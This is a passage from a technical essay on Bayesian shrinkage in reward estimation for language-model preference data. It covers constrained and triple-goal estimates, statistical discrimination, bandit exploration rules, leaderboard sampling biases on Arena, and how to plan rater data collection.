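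Thomas Louis in 1984 and Malay Ghosh in 1992 proposed *constrained* estimates, which have the right spread. Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, gives a convenient approximation. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of the shrunken estimates, $s^2$ is their variance and $\bar v$ is the average uncertainty that remains, the constrained estimate is

$$d_i=\bar\theta+\sqrt{\frac{s^2+\bar v}{s^2}}\;(\hat\theta_i-\bar\theta).$$

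For B's responses, $s^2$ is 0.25 and $\bar v$ is 0.75, so the formula doubles every distance from 5.5. A rating of 8 now gives 6.75, and 6.7% of B's responses pass the mark of 7. That is the correct share, but only 27% of those that pass are truly 7 or better. The mean squared error rises from 0.75 to 1.

Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, wanted one set of estimates that would give good ranks, a good picture of the spread and reasonable individual values. Their method first estimates the distribution of the true values by averaging the probabilities for all $k$ items,

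$$\bar G(t)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(\theta_i\le t\mid \text{data}).$$

It then sorts the items by expected rank. The $r$th lowest item gets the value at which $\bar G$ equals $(2r-1)/(2k)$.

The original three responses were all rated 8. Their triple-goal estimates are about 7.76 for A, 6.72 for C and 5.69 for B, compared with 7.25, 6.8 and 6.13 under ordinary shrinkage. The triple-goal estimates are more spread out, which nearly doubles the gap between A and B. A better overall distribution therefore does not protect a good response by a weak generator.

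Lee compared these methods in 702 simulated settings. Ordinary shrinkage that accounted for uncertainty about the prior had the lowest error for individual values in all 702. Constrained estimates captured the spread better in 694 settings, and triple-goal estimates did so in 688. In one set of simulations where the scores differed widely in reliability, triple-goal estimates also ranked the items 8% to 17% more accurately than raw scores. But triple-goal estimates depend heavily on the assumed prior, which *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) lists as a limitation. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) calls the method "not robust" for the same reason.

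Some decisions can use probabilities instead of a single number. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling*, studied about 100 US job training centres and reported each centre's probability of belonging to the lower, middle or upper tier, to inform decisions about contracts. Similarly, a dataset could record that B's response, which was rated 8, has a 16% chance of having a true quality above 7 and a 10% chance of having one below 5. Users could then apply a cutoff that suits their purpose.

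### The Clemente problem

Constrained and triple-goal estimates correct the spread of a whole collection, while other methods are designed to keep individual cases far from the average from being shrunk too much. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls this excessive shrinkage the "Clemente problem", because shrinkage had pulled Roberto Clemente's estimated batting average down too far.

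In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine of the ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Shrinking toward zero lowered the average squared error for each of the nine and reduced the total from 10.12 to 8.13, but it almost doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. Unusual cases like the tenth also reduce the total gain from shrinkage, as *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (2023) traces the bias in their estimates to using the same prior variance for everyone when some individuals really vary more than others.

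A simple remedy is the limited translation rule, which Fay and Herriot used to keep estimates within $k$ standard errors of the raw figure. If the rating $y$ is above the target, the estimate is

$$\max\!\big(\hat\theta,\;y-k\sqrt V\big),$$

and if it is below the target, the estimate is the smaller of $\hat\theta$ and $y+k\sqrt V$.

Efron and Morris tried two limits on shrinkage for their 18 batters. A limit of 0.68 standard errors reduced the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 times the raw average's to 1.52 times, and kept 80% of shrinkage's expected reduction in error. It raised Clemente's estimate from .290 to .351, very close to his later average of .346, but the total squared error for all 18 players rose from 5.01 to about 5.8. A looser limit gave Clemente .334 and reduced the total to about 4.5. Both limits made Thurman Munson's estimate worse. His early average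 was low through bad luck, so he needed full shrinkage, but the rule can't distinguish an exceptional player from a lucky or unlucky one.

Another approach is to change the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior, values far from the average are extremely rare, so the estimate discounts most of a very high score as luck. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) replaced the normal prior with priors that have heavier tails. With a double exponential prior, the pull toward the average levels off as the score gets farther from it, much as in limited translation. With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull eventually fades to nothing. On the batting data, the Cauchy prior raised Clemente's estimate to .314 and lowered the total squared error by 5%.

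Pericchi and Pérez also show that a developer can get the same estimates by keeping the normal prior and giving more weight to errors on exceptional values. This makes sense for someone searching for outstanding responses. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2010) makes a similar point about drugs, where shrinking the best candidate as much as Clemente's batting average might be less desirable.

Heavy tails do little for a response with only one rating, though. If B's true qualities have a double exponential distribution with the same variance of 1, a rating of 10 gives an estimate of about 6.77, still below 7 and close to the 6.63 under the normal prior. A single rating is so noisy that even a 10 is weak evidence of an exceptional answer. The prior's shape starts to matter once the evidence is strong. If nine ratings average 9.5, the estimate is 9.03, compared with 8.5 under the normal prior.

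The next table compares the methods for B's responses.

| Method | Estimate for a rating of 8 | Rating needed to reach 7 | Responses that pass | Share of these truly 7 or better | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rating | 8.00 | 7.0 | 22.7% | 18% | 3.00 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 6.13 | 11.5 | 0.13% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Constrained estimate | 6.75 | 8.5 | 6.7% | 27% | 1.00 |
| Limited translation, $k=1$ | 6.27 | 8.7 | 5.3% | 29% | 0.99 |
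| Ordinary shrinkage, average of nine ratings | 7.38 | 7.5 | 4.2% | 72% | 0.25 |

The constrained estimate and limited translation both make it possible for B's best responses to be accepted, and they reduce overall accuracy only modestly. But more than two thirds of the responses they accept are worse than 7. With nine ratings per response, ordinary shrinkage accepts almost as many responses, and most of them are 7 or better. A developer who can't afford nine ratings for every response could use one of the other two methods to choose which responses to rate again.

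### The same formula for job applicants

Economists know the shrinkage formula from the theory of *statistical discrimination*. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that an employer without any prejudice could still pay members of two groups differently. The employer sees an applicant's noisy test score $y$ and estimates productivity as

$$(1-B)\,y+B\,m_g,$$

where $m_g$ is the average productivity of the applicant's group. If pay equals expected productivity, two applicants with the same score get different pay when their groups have different averages. A's and B's responses got 7.25 and 6.13 for the same rating in exactly this way. *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018) contrasts this with taste-based discrimination, in which employers simply prefer one group.

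*Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) explains that pay can differ between groups even when firms care only about skill and know that it is unrelated to group membership. The test only has to be more informative about one group than about the other.

Suppose the true quality of answers has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1 in both English and Portuguese, but the noise variance of a rating is 1 in English and 3 in Portuguese. An answer with a true quality of 8 then gets an average estimate of 7 in English and 6.5 in Portuguese, while an answer with a true quality of 4 gets 5 in English and 5.5 in Portuguese. Shrinkage pulls both estimates closer to the mean in Portuguese, although the average over all answers is 6 in both languages.

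Because the averages are equal, Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in 1977 that Phelps's model did not describe economic discrimination. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), they proposed using the term only when two groups with the same distribution of productivity receive different pay on average. This can happen when pay is not a linear function of the estimate, for example because employers dislike risk.

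A pass mark also produces unequal results. In both languages, 15.9% of answers are truly 7 or better, but 7.9% of the English answers and only 2.3% of the Portuguese ones are estimated to be. With a pass mark of 5, 98% of Portuguese answers pass, compared with 92% of English ones. Noisier ratings therefore hurt a group when the standard is high and help it when the standard is low. Because training usually selects the best responses, noisier ratings would mostly hurt.

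### Accuracy and fair treatment

The case for using accurate group information is that ignoring it leads to more mistakes. In the running example, relying on the rating alone quadruples the mean squared error. In hiring, mistakes harm people too, including better applicants who lose a job to someone with a lucky score. Employers also have to generalise from other people, since a test score is evidence only because similar scores predicted how earlier applicants performed.

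The opposing argument is that a rule can be accurate on average and still be unfair to the person it misjudges. An excellent applicant from a group with a low average loses the job because of other people's results, which the applicant did not cause and can't change. The employer makes fewer mistakes, but the best members of the lower group are harmed, and harmed repeatedly if every employer uses the same average. The average may also be low because of earlier discrimination, in which case an accurate estimate extends its effects. These objections hold even if every number in the formula is correct, so improving the prior would not resolve them.

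Hiding group membership may not help. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) studies a lender who can't see applicants' groups, and shows that qualified applicants from the group with the lower average can still be less likely to get a loan. Affirmative action raised their chances modestly and lowered those of qualified applicants from the other group. Collecting more information about applicants from the lower-average group also raised their chances, but left the other group's roughly unchanged.

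More information has a similar effect on responses. When each response has one rating, 67% of A's responses that are truly 7 or better get an estimate of at least 7, compared with about 1% of B's. Giving each of B's responses nine ratings raises B's share to 45%, which is still below the 67% that A reaches with one rating per response.

A low score can't wrong a response, and a language model has no evident claim to fair treatment by a reward estimator. The objection that individuals should not be penalized for their group's record is therefore weak here. A developer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible can use accurate averages without doing B an injustice.

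The practical objections do carry over. The errors fall mainly on good responses by weak or unknown generators, and a policy can't learn from responses it never trains on. A generator's average may reflect raters' taste or a judge's preference for related models. A low estimate can also reduce a generator's chance of getting more ratings, which would make an early error last.

Rankings can also affect people. If a company's new model ranks low because of the company's earlier models, its staff and investors lose out, as do the users whom the new model would have served better. The staff and investors can fairly ask for a ranking based on the model's own results. Some groups in preference data also consist of people. A dataset may include answers by human writers, and PEBS pulls each rater's scale toward that of the whole population. A reward model for individual users that pulled their preferences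 toward those of the population would serve people with unusual tastes less well, and they could raise the same objection as the job applicant.

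## How early estimates decide which models are sampled next

A good newcomer's first estimates are usually too low, but further ratings correct them. The error lasts only if a low estimate leads to fewer new ratings, so a prior can entrench incumbents only when the estimates influence which models are sampled next.

Such loops can easily arise when a developer stops collecting responses from generators with low estimates, a service sends most requests to the model with the best score, or a leaderboard shows its top models more often than the rest.

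### Recovery without a loop

Suppose a platform keeps rating model C's responses whatever its estimate is. C's true average is 8 and its estimate starts at 6. The weight on that starting value falls as described earlier, so after $J$ responses with one rating each, the expected estimate is

$$6+2\cdot\frac{J}{J+4}.$$

The estimate for C is 7.0 after 4 ratings, 7.5 after 12 and 7.8 after 36, so the prior delays C's recognition but doesn't prevent it. However, if C's early responses went into a training set with their first reward estimates, the developer has to recompute those estimates, because they don't update automatically.

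### Dropping newcomers after four ratings

Suppose the developer stops sampling any newcomer whose estimate is below A's average of 7 after four ratings. Half the weight in the estimate is still on the starting value of 6, so C's ratings have to average at least 8 for its estimate to reach 7. They average less than 8 half the time, and the developer then drops C. If the developer used the raw average instead, it would drop C only 16% of the time, but it would also keep more weak newcomers.

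The developer's third option is to add a margin for uncertainty to the estimate before comparing it with 7. After four ratings, the remaining uncertainty about a newcomer's average has a standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows the results of adding this amount. The last two columns assume that newcomers' averages vary around 6 with a variance of 1, as in the prior, so about 16% of newcomers are better than A.

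| Basis for the decision | Chance of keeping C | Chance of keeping a newcomer that averages 6 | Share of better-than-A newcomers kept | Share of kept newcomers better than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken estimate | 50% | 2.3% | 33% | 66% |
| Raw average | 84% | 16% | 68% | 45% |
| Shrunken estimate plus 0.71 | 92% | 28% | 80% | 38% |

Even with a perfectly accurate prior, a developer who decides by the shrunken estimate drops two thirds of the newcomers that are better than A. The estimates are accurate on average, since newcomers with an estimate of 6.6 do average 6.6 as a group, but the developer is using a best guess to decide whether to stop collecting data. Dropping C loses every good response it would have written later, whereas keeping a mediocre newcomer a little longer takes a few ratings.

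When the developer does drop C, its four ratings average about 7.2 and its estimate is about 6.6, on average. Both stay there.

Collecting more ratings before deciding reduces the chance that the developer drops C from 12% with 12 ratings to 0.4% with 36. The developer would still drop a newcomer that averages 7.2 in 40% of cases after 36 ratings, but losing a model that is barely better than A does little harm.

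### Greedy choice

The theory of *multi-armed bandits* deals with this kind of problem. In each round, a decision-maker picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and learns only about that option. A *greedy* rule always picks the option with the highest current estimate. If the best option fails on its first trial and a worse one succeeds, the greedy rule can stay with the worse one forever.

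Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, considers two options with rewards between 0 and 1 and a correct prior that gives one a higher average reward than the other. He proves that the probability that the greedy rule never tries the lower option is at least the gap between the two prior averages.

The proof tracks the favourite's estimated lead. Under a correct prior, new evidence can raise or lower this lead but doesn't change it on average. The greedy rule switches only if the lead falls to zero or below, so the cases without a switch must account for all of the initial lead. Since the lead can't exceed 1, the probability of never switching is at least as large as the initial lead.

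C starts one point behind A on the 10-point scale, a gap of 0.1, so the theorem gives a probability of at least 10%. The true probability here is 100%, because A's estimate stays near 7 and C's estimate of 6 can't rise without a first rating. A purely greedy rule never gives C the four ratings that the developer above allowed it.

Bandit theorists measure such failures by *regret*, the reward lost compared with always picking the best option. Slivkins shows that the greedy rule's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while good rules keep it close to the square root of that number. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive probability of failure as typical, and reports proofs that failure remains a substantial risk even when every option starts with many samples.

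Greedy rules do better when there are many options, because some good ones will have early luck. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls this "free" exploration and finds that the greedy rule beats leading alternatives in several experiments. For a sequential version of the rule and a suitable prior, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that regret grows at about the square root of the number of rounds, provided there are more options than that square root. For 5 million votes, about as many as Arena has collected, this condition requires more than 2,200 models, and PRISM has only 21. Even with thousands of models, the result only means that a developer will find some good model, not necessarily C.

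### Rules that allow for uncertainty

An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule picks the option with the highest plausible value instead of the highest estimate. With a bonus of two standard deviations, C's upper bound starts at 8 and A's stays at about 7, so C gets the next rating. The bonus shrinks as ratings arrive, so the rule soon stops favoring a weak newcomer.

*Thompson sampling* draws a random value for each model from the range that is still plausible given the evidence, and picks the model with the highest draw. C's first draw beats A's 7 about 16% of the time. If unlucky early ratings put C's estimate at 6.6 after four ratings, its draw still beats A's 29% of the time, so C keeps getting ratings that could correct the estimate. A newcomer with an estimate of 6 after 36 ratings beats A less than 0.1% of the time.

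*Successive elimination* drops an option only when the evidence shows with high confidence that another is better. The unlucky C has an estimate of 6.6, and a margin of two standard deviations extends up to 8.0, so this rule would keep C as well.

Exploration of this kind has also done well with real records of job applicants. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared a Fortune 500 firm's recruiters with two algorithms that choose whom to interview, using applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. One algorithm picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and the other is a UCB rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Both update their predictions as results come in.

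| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |

The prediction-only algorithm favoured applicants who resembled those with a good record at the firm. The UCB rule selected many more people from groups with little data. Its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the prediction-only algorithm's, but still far above the recruiters'. The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants they would have selected. Li and her co-authors inferred the missing outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed.

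### When the records depend on where people looked

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a loop in which the starting values can decide the outcome. In its model, an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day, with probabilities proportional to the number of crimes on record in each, and any crime the officer sees is added to the record. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols is a random draw whose distribution depends only on the starting counts, so it need not be even. With counts of 609 and 379, which the paper's simulations take from Oakland, the first neighbourhood would keep getting about 62% of the visits. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the visits.

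Sending the officer to a random neighbourhood each day would reveal the true rates. Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for existing software. If the police spend 90% of their time in one neighbourhood, the software should discard 90% of the incidents they observe there and 10% of those in the other. In simulations with the Oakland data, patrols settled near the correct proportions after this correction.

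The analogy with language models is partial, because the software in this model counts crimes without dividing by visits, whereas a generator's average doesn't rise just because it has more ratings. A platform would have the same problem if it sampled models in proportion to their total wins.

Averages can also be biased if good early results lead to more samples. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that every option's average is then too low in expectation. An option with a lucky start gets more samples, which bring its average back down, while one with an unlucky start gets few, so its average stays low. Suppose the developer collects thousands more ratings whenever C survives the decision after four ratings. C's raw average then ends near 8 half the time and near 7.2 the other half, for an expected value of 7.6.

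In a simulation with three options, Nie and colleagues found that this bias soon disappeared for the best option under a UCB rule but levelled off under a greedy one. The other options could remain underrated under both rules. A hierarchical prior that takes its overall average from such data would make the initial estimates for new models too low.

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that favouring options with good results during sampling biases their averages downward, while stopping when results look good, or reporting the option that did best, biases them upward. The net bias can therefore be positive or negative.

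### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for unequal sampling and selective reporting on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They analysed 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

They found that Arena showed some providers' models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for a single model was 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena had also almost stopped sampling 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as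 retired. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, find that removing an influential model can reorder much of a ranking, so retiring models can also affect how the remaining ones rank.

Access to the data is valuable because developers can train on it. Singh's group trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to the kind of question that Arena's visitors ask.

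Some providers could also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model Meta then made public entered the leaderboard in second place.

Picking the best of several scores gives an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, Singh's group submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. A provider that can choose between them will publish the higher score. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so part of a higher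 score reflects a better model.

Established companies benefited from access to private testing and more frequent sampling, not from shrinkage. The scoring method in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has no prior that pulls a model's score toward any company's average.

Shrinkage would have reduced the benefit of private testing by pulling the best version's score toward the average of all the versions the provider tested. If those versions were identical copies, the score would have moved almost all the way to the average. Applying shrinkage this way requires the scores of the withdrawn versions, which Arena doesn't publish.

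### Arena's reply and its current policy

In its reply, Arena disputed several of the figures. It put the open models' share at 40.9% and objected to a claim of 8.8%, which left out open-weight models such as Llama. The shares in Singh's paper for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Singh et al. and Arena disagree more about private testing. Singh et al. simulated its effect and report in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. Arena also said that any provider may test private versions, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025.

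New votes remove the error from a lucky score, but they don't show how many versions a provider tried. The programmer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing this point, arguing that withdrawn scores would help people judge how well companies build models.

Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to improve its visitors' experience. This creates a feedback loop between scores and sampling, but the loop is unlikely to hold a newcomer's score near the prior. By the time a model has the 1,000 votes that Arena requires, a prior like the one in the running example would have a weight of only 0.4%. The loop has larger effects on the precision of the scores and on who gets training data.

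The sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues originally proposed would favour new models. It samples each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. If two pairs have equally variable votes, a pair with 100 votes is about 1,000 times as likely to be sampled next as one with 10,000. Singh's group recommended returning to this rule.

Arena has instead kept some discretion over sampling. The April 2026 version of its policy describes sampling as "typically uniform" for public models, with adjustments such as showing new or leading models more often. Arena's undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps the general wording but drops that example. Under both versions, Arena allows several private tests, subject to capacity, and sends the results only to the provider. If the provider later releases a privately tested model,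 the model's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models.

Both versions of the policy state that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Chiang's method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of sampling that pair of models. This corrects for an uneven mix of opponents, but a rarely sampled model still has a wide margin of error.

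### A head start for established developers

A prior based on the developer's record would build an advantage for established companies into the estimates. With the earlier bonus of 0.8 points for a good record, an established company's new model starts at 6.8 and an unknown company's at 6. If both models have a true average of 7.5 and their starting estimates are equally uncertain, the 0.8-point gap shrinks on average to 0.4 points after 4 ratings each, and to 0.08 after 36.

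The head start matters much more under the earlier rule, which drops newcomers whose estimate is below 7 after four ratings. The established company's model must average 7.2 in those ratings to be kept, and the unknown company's model must average 8. Although the models are equally good, the developer running the test keeps the established company's model 62% of the time and the unknown company's 31%.

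A greedy choice between the two puts the unknown company's model at an even greater disadvantage. It rates the established company's model first, and rates the other only if the first model's estimate falls below 6. If the prior is correct, then in more than half of such cases the unknown company's model is never rated. The company then also has no record to help its later models.

There is still a reasonable case for using the record to decide which model to test first. If the prior is correct, the unknown company's model is better only 29% of the time, so someone who can test just one model should test the established company's. Ignoring the record would also waste more ratings on weak models. But these reasons don't justify never testing the unknown company's model.

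A UCB rule can use the record without excluding the unknown company's model. With a bonus of two standard deviations, the upper bound starts at 8.8 for the established company's model and 8.0 for the unknown company's. If the established company's model performs exactly as expected, its upper bound falls to just under 8 after eight ratings, and the rule then samples the other model. A developer can also use the record to estimate rewards but ignore it when choosing which models to sample. The estimates still benefit from the record, and every new model gets the ratings that could show its starting value was wrong.

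Companies also improve or decline, which makes an old record less reliable. In an extension of their hiring study, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality over time and found that algorithms that explored learned about these changes more effectively. Similarly, if an unknown company makes a sudden advance, a developer-level prior will still reflect its older models until someone rates the new one.

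## Collecting preference data for a hierarchical model

New ratings correct a wrong average only if the estimator gives them the right weight. Many datasets lack the information to calculate that weight, because an estimator with only one rating per response can't separate rater noise from real differences between responses. Data collectors must plan for this.

### Measuring the noise

The simplest solution is to have two people rate the same response. Their scores differ only because of noise, so half the average squared difference between them estimates $V$. For responses by one generator, the two sets of ratings also give the shrinkage weight directly:

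$$B=\frac{V}{V+T}=1-\operatorname{corr}(y_1,y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the first and second ratings of each response. In the running example the correlation is 0.25 and $B$ is 0.75.

Estimating $B$ takes few repeat ratings. If $n$ responses are rated twice, the standard error of $B$ in the example is about $0.94/\sqrt n$, or 0.09 with a hundred responses. Using a wrong weight $w$ adds $(V+T)(w-B)^2$ to the mean squared error. With a hundred repeats, the added error averages about 0.035, which is 5% of the minimum error of 0.75. A developer who wants a separate weight for each of 21 generators needs about 2,100 repeats to estimate each weight with the same precision.

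The second rating has to come from a different person, because the noise includes differences in taste. If the same person rates a response twice, $V$ comes out too small. The responses rated more than once should also be a random sample. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) started with three raters per response and added two more when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This improves the scores of disputed responses, but estimating the noise from those responses alone would overstate it.

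Each rater should also see responses from many generators. Otherwise a harsh group of raters looks the same in the data as a weak generator. Differences between raters can also be confused with differences between tasks. In the HelpSteer3 data of Wang and colleagues, one company's raters handled general, science and coding prompts, and another company's handled the multilingual ones. Most of the first group's verdicts were clear preferences, while the second group's clustered around a tie. The companies may have trained their raters differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Having both companies rate some of the same pairs could have distinguished between these explanations.

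### The same prompts for every generator

Generators also need to answer the same prompts. In the running example, legal answers score half a point below others, so a generator that gets only legal questions looks half a point worse than it is. People chose their own topics in PRISM, so Kirk and colleagues warn that a model's average score depends on who asks it what. Their hypothetical example is that men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about aliens. In their data, Zephyr-7B ranked high on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

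Shared prompts mainly help by removing this bias, but they also reduce noise slightly. Suppose half of the variance in quality within a generator comes from the prompts and affects all generators equally. With one rating per response, the difference between two generators' average ratings over $n$ prompts has variance $8/n$ if the prompts differ and $7/n$ if they are the same.

Each prompt needs responses from only some of the generators. UltraFeedback drew four of its 17 models at random for each instruction, so any two models should have about 2,800 instructions in common. HelpSteer3 used two of 17 models per prompt, which gives each pair about 300 shared prompts if the draws were even.

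We can separate the effect of a prompt from the variation between answers to it only if the same generator answers the same prompt more than once. PRISM's later turns include such repeated answers, but only from the model the participant liked best. The same person also scores both answers, so the difference between the scores still mixes real variation with noise.

### More responses or more ratings

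With a limited budget, a developer has to choose between rating more responses and rating each one more often. Suppose the aim is to estimate a model's average, using $n$ responses with $r$ ratings each. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(T+\frac{V}{r}\right).$$

If responses cost nothing, the cost of the data depends only on the total number of ratings $R=nr$. The variance is $(rT+V)/R$, which for a fixed $R$ is smallest with one rating per response. A second rating of the same response averages out only some of the rater's noise, while a rating of a new response also averages out differences between responses.

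If each response costs $c_y$ and each rating $c_r$, the total cost is $n(c_y+rc_r)$. For a fixed budget, the best $r$ minimises

$$\left(T+\frac Vr\right)(c_y+rc_r)=Tc_y+Vc_r+rTc_r+\frac{Vc_y}{r}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

$$r^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_y}{c_r}\cdot\frac{V}{T}}.$$

If a response costs three times as much as a rating, and the noise variance is three times the true variance, the best number of ratings per response is 3. The table assumes a budget of 600, with a cost of 3 per response and 1 per rating.

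| Ratings per response | Responses | Variance of the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.0267 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.0213 |
| 9 | 50 | 0.0267 |

The exact number matters little, since anything from two to five is within 7% of the best result. In ordinary chat, a response usually costs far less than paying a person to read and rate it. With the example's variances, a second rating is worthwhile only if a response costs more than two thirds as much as a rating. This could happen when a model works for hours on a task or an expert has to write each prompt.

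Ratings of a generator's other responses can't cancel the error in a single response's own rating; they only help to estimate the generator's average. With one rating each, comparing two responses by the same generator identifies the better one 67% of the time. This rises to 75% with three ratings each and 83% with nine.

Even so, a developer who only wants some good responses doesn't need nine ratings for each. Suppose model A generates responses for free, the budget covers 900 ratings, and the developer wants the best 50 responses for training. The table shows how far the true quality of the selected responses is above A's average.

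| Ratings per response | Responses rated | True advantage of the best 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 450 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 300 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.69 |

Collecting many ratings per response makes sense when the set of responses is fixed, as in a test set, or when an important decision depends on the score of an individual response.

Training a reward model is closer to estimating an average, since random errors cancel over many pairs. But more data help only if they suit the purpose. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from a safety dataset could do better on RewardBench than 140,000 from an older general one. Results from HelpSteer2 seem to favour repeated ratings. A Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, which had at least three raters per response, and 66.1 after training on its predecessor, which had one. But HelpSteer2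 also had better and more varied responses and stricter filtering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra ratings.

### Choosing what to rate next

Under a fixed plan, many ratings go to comparisons whose results are easy to predict. Active methods use the ratings collected so far to choose the next comparison.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reward models. Gemini Nano, a small model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and an algorithm chose two of them for a simulated rater to compare. The reward model consisted of ten small networks, whose disagreement measured its uncertainty. The best method was double Thompson sampling, which picks a network at random and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different response. This method needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match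 the performance that randomly chosen pairs reached after 30,000.

The measure of uncertainty also helped the reward model correct early mistakes. In one example, the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. At some points the reward model trained with double Thompson sampling scored the second response higher, but the first could still have been better within the margin of error, and the model eventually ranked them correctly. A method that used only predicted rewards ended with the wrong ranking.

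A third method chose the pair on which the networks disagreed most. It learned quickly at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting responses that earlier comparisons had shown to be poor.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) nevertheless used a version of this rule successfully. Its algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, and the algorithm picks the pair on which 100 small networks disagree most about which response the rater will prefer. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, for example, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The rule may work better here because the policy improves during collection, so fewer of its candidates are poor.

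With fewer than 20,000 choices, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters matched the result of conventional training on 200,000. Some of this gain comes from updating the policy as choices were collected, since a version that chose pairs at random also clearly beat conventional training. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. In both studies, the same simulated rater supplied the training choices and judged the final results. Human raters may get tired or share a bias that such a test can't reveal.

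Other work tries to direct questions to where the answers matter most. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus on the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy, and prove a bound on the total loss from exploration. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus that is larger where existing data are sparse.

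These methods choose among responses from a single policy, so they can't ensure that a new generator gets ratings. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) developed a method for comparing students' essays that is closer to that problem because it ranks whole items. Their hierarchical model assumes that the items' scores come from one normal distribution and estimates its spread from the comparisons. They simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items with 5 to 30 comparisons per item, and tested six ways of choosing pairs.

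At low and moderate noise, the best rule was to pick the pair whose result the model could predict least well. At the highest noise level, more accurate rankings came from picking the comparison expected to spread the estimated scores furthest apart relative to their uncertainty.

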